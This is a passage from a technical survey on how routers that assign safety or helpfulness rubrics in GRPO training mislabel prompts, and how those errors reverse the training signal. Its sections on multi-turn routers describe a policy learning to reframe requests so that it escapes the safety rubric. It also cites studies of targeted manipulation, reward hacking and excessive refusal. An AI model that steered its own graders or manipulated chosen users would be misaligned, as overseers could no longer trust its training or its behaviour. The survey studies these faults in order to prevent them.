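### When trained annotators disagree

All of this assumes that a correct label exists, and the annotator data gives some reason to doubt that. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 of the difficult WildGuardMix prompts, and 28% of the labels switched between harmful and harmless. Agreement between the annotators had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These prompts were chosen for being uncertain, so the error rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower.

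AI annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of language models on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, and found that every pair gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples. In Mo and colleagues' collection, three models did not fully agree on 38% of the conversations, although full agreement there also required naming the same categories.

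Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, argue that when two models read the same short definition and disagree, the definition is incomplete. They wrote a long document for each kind of harm, with rulings on edge cases. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. Three people and three AI models from different companies then used these documents to label the intent of 392 conversations. For nonviolent crime, the people did not all agree on 30.1% of conversations, and the models did not all agree on 8.4%. For harassment, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%. On real chatbot conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the long document reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

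This is good evidence that many disputes are about wording, but weaker evidence that the resulting labels are right, because models trained on similar text could share the same misreading. However, Berlin and Swanda report that the models' labels came closer to expert judgments under the long documents than under shorter definitions. The weakest model they tested still disagreed far more than the others, so a detailed policy helps only if the router can follow it.

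The counterargument is that some disagreements are about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement between experts in mental-health safety testing to their different frameworks and norms. *PluriHarms* (2026) treats disagreement over harm as information worth keeping, and reports that safety models predicted people's judgments significantly better when aligned to the individual. More detailed rules would commit the developer to one side without resolving such differences.

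Both arguments can be accepted if misrouting is defined against a written policy. Once the developer has taken a side, there is a correct label under that policy, and an expert who objects to the label is objecting to the policy, not the router. The drawback is that a router can have a very low misrouting rate under a bad policy. Where the policy leaves a prompt open, the prompt is disputed rather than misrouted. Counting disputed prompts as errors makes a router look worse than it is, while dropping them hides some of the prompts on which the choice of rubric matters most.

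### Error rates of current classifiers

The agreement figures for OpenAI's moderation labels in the previous section come from a training pipeline, which is unusual. Most published error rates are for guard models, which are classifiers built to screen prompts in deployed systems. These rates are still useful here because developers can use the same models to label training data.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one of the better open classifiers for harmful prompts. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven English test sets. These range from simple safety questions to toxic chat and adversarial requests.

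At those rates, the number of each kind of error depends on how many of the prompts are harmful. If 500 of 10,000 training prompts are harmful, the classifier would miss about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 409 harmless ones, so nearly half of the prompts it sent to the refusal rubric would be harmless. If 5,000 are harmful, it would miss 475 and wrongly flag 215.

HaloGuard's developers also checked 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own written policy. They judged 77% of the misses they reviewed to be harmless, including "Write a plan for world domination", and put the true miss rate at 3.1%. They found that only 3% of the false alarms were labeling mistakes. The lower miss rate deserves some skepticism because they were judging their own product by their own rules. But the review shows that a router's miss rate can change by a factor of three without any change to the router,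 so a developer would need to measure it against the policy that the pipeline is supposed to follow.

The false alarm rate also depends on how close the prompts are to the boundary between harmless and harmful. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven ordinary task sets. It flagged none in two sets of mathematics or coding problems, but 3% to 6% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca, depending on the underlying model. The classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in questions such as how not to "bomb" a school test.

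**Language.** HaloGuard's developers also tested it on their own multilingual data, most of it translated from English. That test is separate from the seven public sets, as the much higher English false-alarm rate shows, so these figures should be compared only with each other:

| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 1.0% | 16.2% |
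| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 8.7% | 62.7% |
| Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other Indic languages | 5.8% | 68.5% |

A pipeline that used this classifier would send about two-thirds of harmless Indic prompts to a refusal rubric. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the two worst groups, but their figures don't really support this. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where false alarms were far rarer.

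Safety does not always get worse outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were at their least safe in English, though it measured refusals by chat models, which is a different task.

**Framing.** Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested guard models in 13 language settings on prompts based on regional AI regulations. Each harmful request had a plain version and one that read like a professional or bureaucratic inquiry, and each version had harmless counterparts:

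| Classifier | Missed, plain | Missed, professional | False alarms, plain | False alarms, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 56% | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 33% | 79% | 22% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 6% | 28% | 27% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 1% | 3% | 6% | 19% |

The first two classifiers use fixed categories of harm and did not get the regional rules, so it is better to describe many of their misses as gaps in their categories. The other two received the relevant rule with each prompt. For gpt-oss-safeguard, professional wording still raised the miss rate from 6% to 28%, which is probably the fairest estimate here of the effect of framing alone. BabelGuard did much better, but Zhao and colleagues had trained it on prompts produced in the same way as the test prompts. The labels are also uncertain, because five AI models assigned them and people agreed with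 81.6% of the labels in a sample.

Safety classifiers vary widely in how well they detect harmful multi-turn conversations. Mishra and colleagues assembled 750 harmful conversations written by people and 222 ordinary ones, all with three user turns. Given a random harmful conversation and a random ordinary one, Llama Guard 3-1B gave the harmful one the higher risk score 69.5% of the time and Qwen3Guard-0.6B did so 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of conversation came from different datasets, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

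*AgentHazard* (2026) tested some of the same classifiers on harmful tasks for computer-use agents, split into steps that each look innocent. Given only the first step, no classifier flagged more than about 4% of the tasks, though this isn't necessarily misrouting, since the first step may break no rule. Given every step, the best classifier still missed 73% of the tasks, and Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which had been nearly perfect on the three-turn conversations, missed 83%. Some of that difference may come from the threshold for flagging, because Mishra and colleagues measured only whether the classifier ranked conversations correctly, which requires no threshold. The larger versions of Qwen3Guard did no better on the agent tasks, which suggests that the problem comes more from these models' training data than from their size.

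## How a wrong label reverses the training signal

A small example shows what a wrong label does to an update. Its numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the safety rubric gives a refusal +1 and compliance −1, and the helpfulness rubric gives the reverse. The policy writes four responses to a harmful prompt, of which three refuse and one complies. The GRPO formula from the first section then gives these advantages:

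| | Reward, safety rubric (right) | Advantage | Reward, helpfulness rubric (wrong) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each of the three refusals** | +1 | +0.58 | −1 | −0.58 |
| **The one compliance** | −1 | −1.73 | +1 | +1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.5 under the right rubric and −0.5 under the wrong one, and the standard deviation is 0.87 under both. The wrong rubric reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so the update pushes the policy toward complying as strongly as it should have pushed it away.

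A judge's random mistakes would largely cancel over many responses, but a wrong label affects every response to the prompt in the same direction. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a milder form of this problem in automatic checkers for mathematics. The errors within a group of eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may only reflect how hard each question was. When the label is wrong and rewards are two-valued, every score is wrong, so sampling more responses doesn't reduce the error.

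Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when rewards take two values, the update for a prompt is a direction, from the low-scoring responses toward the high-scoring ones, multiplied by a length. The length is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of the G responses that score high. A wrong label reverses the direction without changing the length. The length is greatest when the group splits evenly, so a mislabeled prompt has the most effect when the policy produces high-scoring and low-scoring responses about equally often.

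### Errors that stay dormant

If all four responses refuse, they all score −1 under the wrong rubric and every advantage is zero. The wrong label then has no effect until the policy samples a response that complies. Xin points out that the policy can still be updated when the advantages are zero, because many versions of GRPO also penalize it for moving away from a reference model. That penalty doesn't depend on the label.

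How long an error goes without affecting training depends on how often the policy complies and how many responses it writes per prompt. If it complies with a prompt 1% of the time, a group of four responses will contain at least one compliance about 4% of the time, and a group of 16 about 15% of the time. Under the wrong rubric, a single compliant response also gets a larger advantage in the group of 16 (+3.87) than in the group of four.

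Many errors probably have no effect at first. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models. But a policy early in its safety training may comply more often than those models did, and training samples each prompt repeatedly, so the share of errors that eventually take effect could be much higher.

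Real rubrics also seldom give every refusal the same score, and GRPO magnifies small differences. If one of four refusals scores slightly higher for helpfulness because it adds some background, it gets the same +1.73 that full compliance got in the example. A helpfulness rubric could therefore move the policy toward fuller answers in small steps, even if the policy never fully complied at the start.

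Once compliance appears, it should spread slowly at first. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition between good and bad responses to a prompt. When the reward is always reversed, the total probability p of the bad responses grows at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. Growth at p = 1% is about 127 times slower than at p = 50%. At exactly zero there is no growth, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples. However, language models rarely give a fluent response a probability of exactly zero, so this is weak protection over a long run.

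### When compliance pays on average

A single reversed update matters little if correct updates on similar prompts outweigh it. Let e be the miss rate among prompts that the policy treats alike. Let S be the safety gap, the number of points by which refusal beats compliance under the safety rubric, and let H be the helpfulness gap, the number of points by which compliance beats refusal under the helpfulness rubric. The router sends a share e of these prompts to the helpfulness rubric and the rest to the safety rubric, so:

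average gain from complying = e × H − (1 − e) × S

This is positive when e is greater than S ÷ (S + H). In the example both gaps are 2 points, so the threshold is one half. But suppose a developer scores harmful prompts as pass or fail, for a gap of 1 point, and harmless prompts on a scale where full compliance scores 10 points more than refusal. The threshold is then 1/11, so complying with harmful prompts scores higher on average than refusing once the router misses more than about 9% of them.

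The formula applies when the update preserves the size of reward differences, as in Dr. GRPO, the variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO gives a different answer. If k of the G responses comply, the reward for each compliance under the safety rubric is S × (G − k)/G below the group's mean. The standard deviation is S × √(k(G − k))/G. Dividing the first by the second cancels S, and H cancels in the same way under the helpfulness rubric:

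- advantage of compliance under the safety rubric = −√((G − k)/k)
- advantage of compliance under the helpfulness rubric = +√((G − k)/k)

The average over both rubrics is (2e − 1) × √((G − k)/k), which is positive only when e is more than one half, regardless of the gaps. Rad and colleagues derive the same threshold differently. In their analysis, the policy improves if good responses get the high reward more often than bad ones do, and gets worse if they get it less often. Here refusals get the high reward with probability 1 − e and compliances with probability e, and these probabilities are equal when e is one half.

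Normalization protects a developer whose helpfulness scores happen to have the wider range, but it also cancels a safety gap that someone made large on purpose. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy. Developers who do this in a pipeline with a router should check the helpfulness and safety gaps, because the sizes of those gaps will affect training again.

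With more than two reward values, a miss rate of one half only approximates the point where the training signal reverses. Suppose the safety rubric scores a civil refusal 1, a refusal with a lecture 0.7, a half-answer 0.2 and full compliance 0, while the helpfulness rubric scores them 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. After normalization, the average advantage of full compliance becomes positive at a miss rate of 44%, and that of the half-answer at 70%.

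### The same miss rate, spread out or concentrated

Suppose a router misses 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 5%. If the misses are spread evenly over similar prompts, refusal wins easily. If they make up one recognizable cluster, such as a language in which the router catches nothing, compliance wins inside the cluster. The table gives the average advantage of a lone compliance among four responses:

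| | Miss rate | Average advantage of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors spread evenly:** all 1,000 prompts | 5% | −1.56 |
| **Errors concentrated:** the 50 in the cluster | 100% | +1.73 |
| **Errors concentrated:** the other 950 | 0% | −1.73 |

When the errors are spread out, they weaken the push toward refusal by a tenth. Theory and experiment agree that training can usually tolerate this much. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes methods that learn from pairs of responses. It proves that the trained model's error stays near zero with random label flips at rates approaching one half, provided the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough of them. Im and Li expect more damage if the errors fall in the worst possible places. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports no measurable loss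 in training on arithmetic problems when the grader flipped 10% of its verdicts at random. Training with a grader that checked only the answer's format achieved just 30% and 16% of the possible gain in two runs.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin training, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Errors tied to particular inputs, which the policy can't trigger, tend to do gradual or limited damage. A router that reads only the prompt makes this last kind of error.

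The best evidence that the damage is limited comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which Zhang trained small coding models on tests that accept certain wrong programs every time. The share of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow over 400 steps, and the models ended only 0.20 percentage points behind ones trained with better tests. However, these leaky tests still reward correct programs, while misrouting a prompt penalizes the correct response. Wrong answer keys are a closer parallel, because they also mark correct answers wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, keys drawn from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

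The concern about concentrated errors depends on two premises: the policy can recognize the cluster of cases where they occur, and training samples that cluster often enough for the policy to discover compliance there.

### Whether the policy can recognize the cluster

Whether training favors compliance or refusal depends on the router's miss rate among prompts that the policy treats alike. Suppose the 50 missed prompts are all in Hindi and all worded like professional inquiries. If the policy treats such prompts as a separate group, the miss rate is 100% and training favors compliance. If it groups them with 150 similar inquiries in other languages, all of which the router caught, the miss rate is 25% and training favors refusal.

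Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models can make fine distinctions of this kind. They trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users who talked to it as if to a therapist. Some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged only them. It still did so when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

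A router's systematic errors should also often give the policy a cue it can use, because those errors depend on something in the prompt, such as the language or a professional tone, and the policy receives the same text. Randomly mislabeled prompts have no such feature in common. The policy could still memorize individual mislabeled prompts if training repeats them often enough, but that is less likely to carry over to new ones.

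### Whether training reaches it

A cluster of prompts can affect the policy only if it is in the training data, and its effect then depends on its size as well as on how often the policy complies. Kim and colleagues trained with TARS for three passes over their prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt each time, or 24 in total. A policy that complies 1% of the time has about a 21% chance of complying at least once in 24 attempts. Across a cluster of 50 such prompts, about 12 of the 1,200 responses will comply. So an error that has no effect on most of the prompts can still affect training through the others.

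A dozen examples may be too few for a bad behavior to spread. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase tended to appear in bad answers, the outcome depended on how common it was at the start. Phrases that were initially common took over and performance collapsed, while rare ones became rarer and did no lasting harm. However, correct answers also earned full reward in those experiments, so the rare bad behavior had a strong competitor. In a misrouted cluster, refusal earns the lowest score, so rare compliance has no such competitor.

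### Whether refusal could spread into the cluster

The policy uses the same parameters for every cluster, so the 950 correctly labeled prompts may also teach it to refuse inside the mislabeled one. If that effect is strong enough, every group there will be unanimous in refusing, and the error will stay dormant.

When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts, it began to refuse harmless ones as well, so refusal can spread beyond the prompts that taught it. But that experiment never rewarded the model for complying, whereas training on a misrouted cluster does. The opposing pressure from the other 950 prompts also fades as training succeeds, because once the policy reliably refuses them, their groups are also unanimous and produce no advantages. Any compliance inside the cluster still gets a positive advantage. The policy with the highest reward complies in the cluster and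 refuses everywhere else.

The results of Williams and colleagues also count against the reply. Their safety-trained model behaved almost entirely well at the start, yet it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Mixing in general safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training set. The extra data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone. However, Williams and colleagues did not use GRPO, and general safety data may protect less than refusals of closely related requests would. The next section covers experiments with deliberately wrong safety labels, which address the question more directly.

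A penalty for moving away from the reference model could also limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi note that under such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' model settles at a mixture of good and bad responses rather than all good or all bad. If the reference model refuses reliably, the policy might therefore comply with only some of the prompts in the cluster.

### Over-flagged prompts and excessive refusal

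The same arithmetic applies when the router sends a harmless prompt to the refusal rubric. Suppose three of four responses answer the question and one refuses. The refusal gets +1.73 and each answer gets −0.58, so the update trains the policy to refuse a question it should answer. The error has no effect until the policy samples a refusal.

Let f be the share of similar harmless prompts that the router flags. If the gaps between refusal and compliance are the same as before, refusal earns more reward on average when f is greater than H ÷ (S + H). This threshold and the one for compliance add up to one, so changing the weights of the two rubrics lowers the risk of one error and raises the risk of the other. For example, if a developer makes the safety gap four times the helpfulness gap and leaves out the normalization, the router can miss up to 80% of a kind of harmful prompt before compliance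 earns more reward, but refusal earns more once the router flags over 20% of a kind of harmless prompt. With normalization, both thresholds are one half.

Some published error rates are above that. The HaloGuard classifier from the previous section flagged 68.5% of harmless Indic prompts in its developers' tests. If a pipeline used it as the router for such prompts, a lone refusal among four responses would have an average advantage of +0.64, and GRPO would teach the policy to refuse harmless questions in those languages. For English, where it flagged 22.1%, the average advantage would be −0.97, and GRPO would favor helpful answers. The classifier would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary questions than of the prompts in those tests.

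Over-flagging may also cause damage sooner. A policy midway through safety training already refuses some harmless prompts, especially those with alarming words, which are the prompts a router is most likely to flag. Training would then have refusals to reward from the start.

### When the router reads the whole conversation

On the first turn of a conversation, the policy can't influence the label, because the router reads the prompt before the policy writes anything. By the third turn, the router also reads the policy's two earlier replies, which can affect the label and therefore which rubric scores the next reply.

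Suppose the policy generates four conversations from the same opening request. In two of them, its first reply takes the request at face value, the router labels the conversation harmful, and the policy refuses and gets a reward of 0.8. In the other two, its first reply recasts the request as research for a novel, the router labels the conversation harmless, and the policy complies and gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the conversations where it refuses get an advantage of −1 and those where it complies get +1. If training credits the whole conversation, it reinforces both the reply that changed the label and the compliance that followed.

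Because the router here reads more than the prompt, runs in the same group can be scored with different rubrics. Even a small difference between the rubrics' top scores then favors whichever label leads to the higher one. If the safety rubric had the higher top score, the policy could gain by making innocent conversations look suspicious and then refusing. With a router that reads only the prompt, it wouldn't matter that one rubric's best score is 0.8 and the other's is 1, because every response in a group would have the same rubric and GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

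In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied the general problem of training an agent on rewards that may be wrong. In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An agent trained on observed reward will tend to seek out situations where the reward is wrong in its favor. One remedy they examined is to learn about a situation's reward from a source outside that situation.

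This logic suggests that a policy would learn to steer a router, but the closest evidence is about reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that when the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies, the policy still exploited the same weaknesses as in single-turn training.

Hiding the policy's replies from the router would remove the most direct influence. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) similarly left the conversation history out of its classifier's input because the model's earlier behavior could influence the classifier's judgment of the current reply. But a router without the history will miss harm that builds up over several turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that as conversations went on, the simulated user's messages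 generally looked safer while the assistant's replies became less safe.

Other designs keep the history but limit what the policy can gain from it. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the judge receives the whole conversation, but the update applies only to the final reply and treats the earlier turns as fixed context. Training therefore doesn't directly reward an early reply for making a later label more favorable. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a safety monitor on simulated conversations in which each user has a goal marked benign or malicious in advance. The mark is available only to the reward function, and nothing said in the conversation can change it. This works because the researchers choose the goals. For logs of real conversations, someone still has to infer what the user wanted, partly from the policy's replies.

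## Experiments on wrong rubrics and wrong safety labels

No published experiment appears to have varied only the router's mistakes and measured their effect on the trained model. Such an experiment would keep the prompts, rubrics, judge and starting model fixed, send a growing share of harmful prompts to the helpfulness rubric, and count how often the resulting models comply with harmful requests. Researchers don't seem to treat the problem as a separate topic yet. The reliability chapter in Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics has headings for badly built rubrics, judges that apply them unfaithfully, theoretical limits and attacks, but none for choosing the wrong rubric.

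The evidence is therefore indirect. Some experiments gave judges poor rubrics, and others trained models on wrong labels. An audit of two public datasets found something very close to the fault itself, but didn't measure its effect on a model.

### Judges with poor rubrics

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two small judges to pick the better of two responses. They tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where the worse response has the more attractive style. For each example, the model underlying the judge wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 graded each one from 1 to 5. The table shows the judges' accuracy on 300 examples that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor rubric (1 or 2):

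| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so poor rubrics left one judge at chance and pushed the other well below it. Some of this gap comes from the method. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on whether they separated the better response from the worse one, so a rubric that favored the wrong response would have received a low grade. But the result shows that judges don't simply ignore their rubrics. Random rubrics made little difference because most of the rubrics the models wrote for themselves barely changed the judge's confidence.

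Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found similar harm from rubrics that nobody had picked out as bad. They tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. When it saw sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

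Sample responses helped less in other tests. With Llama 3.1-405B as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 57.4% without a rubric to 41.5% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and recovered only to 56.0% when the rubrics were written with sample responses. On a larger collection of human preferences, both judges still did slightly worse with rubrics written with sample responses than with no rubric. Shen and colleagues got GPT-4o to 73.3% on JudgeBench with a more elaborate method, which splits any criterion that many responses satisfy into narrower ones and removes criteria that favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's.

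These results matter most for pipelines whose router is a language model that writes a new rubric for every prompt. The router normally writes the rubric before the policy has produced any responses, and this condition did worst on JudgeBench.

Better judging seems to improve the model trained on the judgments. Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a judge that first decides whether its rubric is helpful or misleading, and judges without the rubric if it seems misleading. When they used this judge to choose training pairs for Tulu3-8B, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, was 25.0%, compared with 19.0% when they used a judge that had no rubrics. For Qwen3-8B the gain was smaller, from 38.2% to 40.9%.

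Mu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to safety training. They trained models with four sizes of judge and kept everything else the same, including the prompt labels. The judges' average accuracy on yes-or-no statements about a response ranged from 44% to 94%. The trained models were about equally safe with all four judges, but refused fewer harmless requests when the judge was larger. The researchers think the small judges mostly rewarded refusal. If so, the small judges' many errors did little harm to safety because they favored caution. Applying a helpfulness rubric to a harmful prompt produces errors in the opposite direction.

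### A good rubric on the wrong prompt

In the experiments with poor rubrics, each rubric was meant for the prompt it was used on. Misrouting usually applies a good rubric to the wrong prompt. A poor rubric is vague or gives credit for things that don't matter, so the judge makes more mistakes, but they don't all favor the same kind of response. A good helpfulness rubric has clear criteria that a judge can apply accurately, so on a harmful request the judge will rank compliance above refusal almost every time.

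Subtracting the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones makes the difference clearer. A perfect judge scores +1, guessing scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. With poor rubrics, Tulu3-8B scores 0.396 − 0.604, or about −0.21, and Qwen3-8B scores about −0.01. On misrouted harmful prompts, a judge could score close to −1 when it compares a refusal with a compliant answer. The experiments on poor rubrics therefore probably understate the harm misrouting can do on a single prompt. They may overstate the harm over a whole training run, because a bad rubric writer can affect every prompt, while misrouting affects only the prompts the router gets wrong.

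Rewriting a vague rubric makes the judge more accurate, but when a harmful prompt is wrongly given a helpfulness rubric, making that rubric more precise doesn't help and could make the reversal more complete. A judge like Kawabata and Sugawara's, which can reject its rubric, might catch some of these cases. However, they trained it on rubrics the model had written for each prompt, so it's unclear whether it would reject a sensible rubric from the wrong category.

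### Refusals marked worse in public datasets

The closest real case of this fault comes from human preference data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, audited PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, two public datasets that developers often use for safety training. Each example consists of a prompt, a response that annotators preferred and one they rejected.

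One HH-RLHF prompt asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The preferred response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Kumar and colleagues explain that a rejected response in HH-RLHF is the less helpful one, not the less safe one, so a refusal can lose to almost any willing reply. Annotators applied a helpfulness standard to a request that called for a refusal, and the effect was the same as if a classifier had mislabeled the prompt.

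Kumar and colleagues give this as a single example and don't count the pairs like it. They did have GPT-4o-mini label every response as safe or unsafe, which allows a rough estimate of a related figure. The last row of this table is calculated from the others:

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 49,388 | 43,452 |
| Preferred response is unsafe | 6.6% | 82.2% |
| Rejected response is safe | 87.2% | 2.1% |
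| Preferred is safe and rejected is unsafe | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| **Preferred is unsafe and rejected is safe** | about 1.8% | about 0.3% |

In most HH-RLHF pairs both responses are safe, so the preference has little to do with safety. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both are unsafe, and annotators marked the less harmful one. The two figures above 80% are therefore not rates of reversed labels. Calling the PKU-SafeRLHF labels effectively inverted, as Kumar and colleagues do, seems too strong for most of these pairs, because preferring the less harmful of two harmful answers is a correct comparison. However, it also rewards a response that the model should never give.

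To get the last row for HH-RLHF, start with the 12.8% of pairs in which the rejected response is unsafe. In 8.0% of all pairs the preferred response is safe as well, which leaves 4.8% where both are unsafe. Subtracting that from the 6.6% of preferred responses that are unsafe gives 1.8%, or about 900 pairs. (This assumes that Kumar and colleagues' filter dropped pairs only for safety reasons.)

That is a small part of the dataset, but most pairs don't contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that do, annotators preferred the unsafe response nearly a fifth of the time. For PKU-SafeRLHF the figure is about 2%, probably because its annotators were asked about safety.

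The estimate depends on safety labels from GPT-4o-mini, which Kumar and colleagues checked on 200 responses from their test sets. People agreed with the label on 99 of the 100 responses it had called unsafe and 87 of the 100 it had called safe, which is accurate enough for a rough figure. A bigger problem is that the estimate probably misses pairs like the one about the senator, because an offer to help isn't unsafe by itself. The number of refusals that lost to a more willing reply could be considerably higher than 900.

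None of this shows how training on the reversed pairs affects a model. For their main training runs, Kumar and colleagues used only the 12% of pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Training a second model on the unfiltered set would have come close to testing the effect, though the two sets also differ greatly in size.

### How 1% of the data made a model refuse everything

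Mu and colleagues provide better evidence that a small amount of unbalanced data can change a model's behavior. The first version of the model they trained on human ratings refused every harmless test prompt, and they traced the problem to the comparisons used to train its reward model.

Annotators rated four responses to each prompt. The instructions called for varied responses but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of the harmless prompts did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as highly as a helpful answer. To fix this, the team replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained a new model.

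The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. It could have such a large effect because the other 99% contained no requests for unsafe content, and therefore probably few refusals. Most of the data on when to refuse was in that 1%, and three quarters of the refusals there were good examples.

The problem here came from missing examples, not from misrouting or wrong labels, and it made the model too cautious instead of too compliant. Still, it suggests that the share of bad data in the whole dataset is a poor guide to the damage, and that its share of the data bearing on the same behavior matters more.

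Mu and colleagues also describe a reward model that was trained on outdated safety data and led to many needless refusals. Adding their rule-based reward reduced those refusals and made the model safer. Labels that were correct under an old policy can become wrong when the policy changes, so a pipeline that stores its labels could develop this fault without anyone making a new mistake.

### Random errors in preference labels

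Researchers have also corrupted labels on purpose, usually at random. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compared two responses on a seven-level scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced some of the labels with levels drawn at random. Three of the seven levels favor each response and one is a tie, so a redrawn label reverses the original preference only about three times in seven. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models on the safety parts of two benchmarks:

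| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed (estimate) | Safety, RewardBench | Safety, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

Safety accuracy fell by less than 5 points even when half of the labels were random. On RewardBench, it fell less than accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions. Small differences in the table may mean little, since the RM-Bench safety score rose by almost 5 points in another test with corrupted labels. HelpSteer2 is a general dataset, so much of the reward models' ability to judge safety may have come from the instruction-tuned model they started from.

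Results for trained policies are less reassuring. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20% or 40% of the pairs in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Another language model judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the dataset's preferred ones. This win rate fell markedly for standard DPO as the share of swapped pairs grew. Variants of DPO designed for noisy labels did better, but their win rates also fell when 40% of the pairs were swapped.

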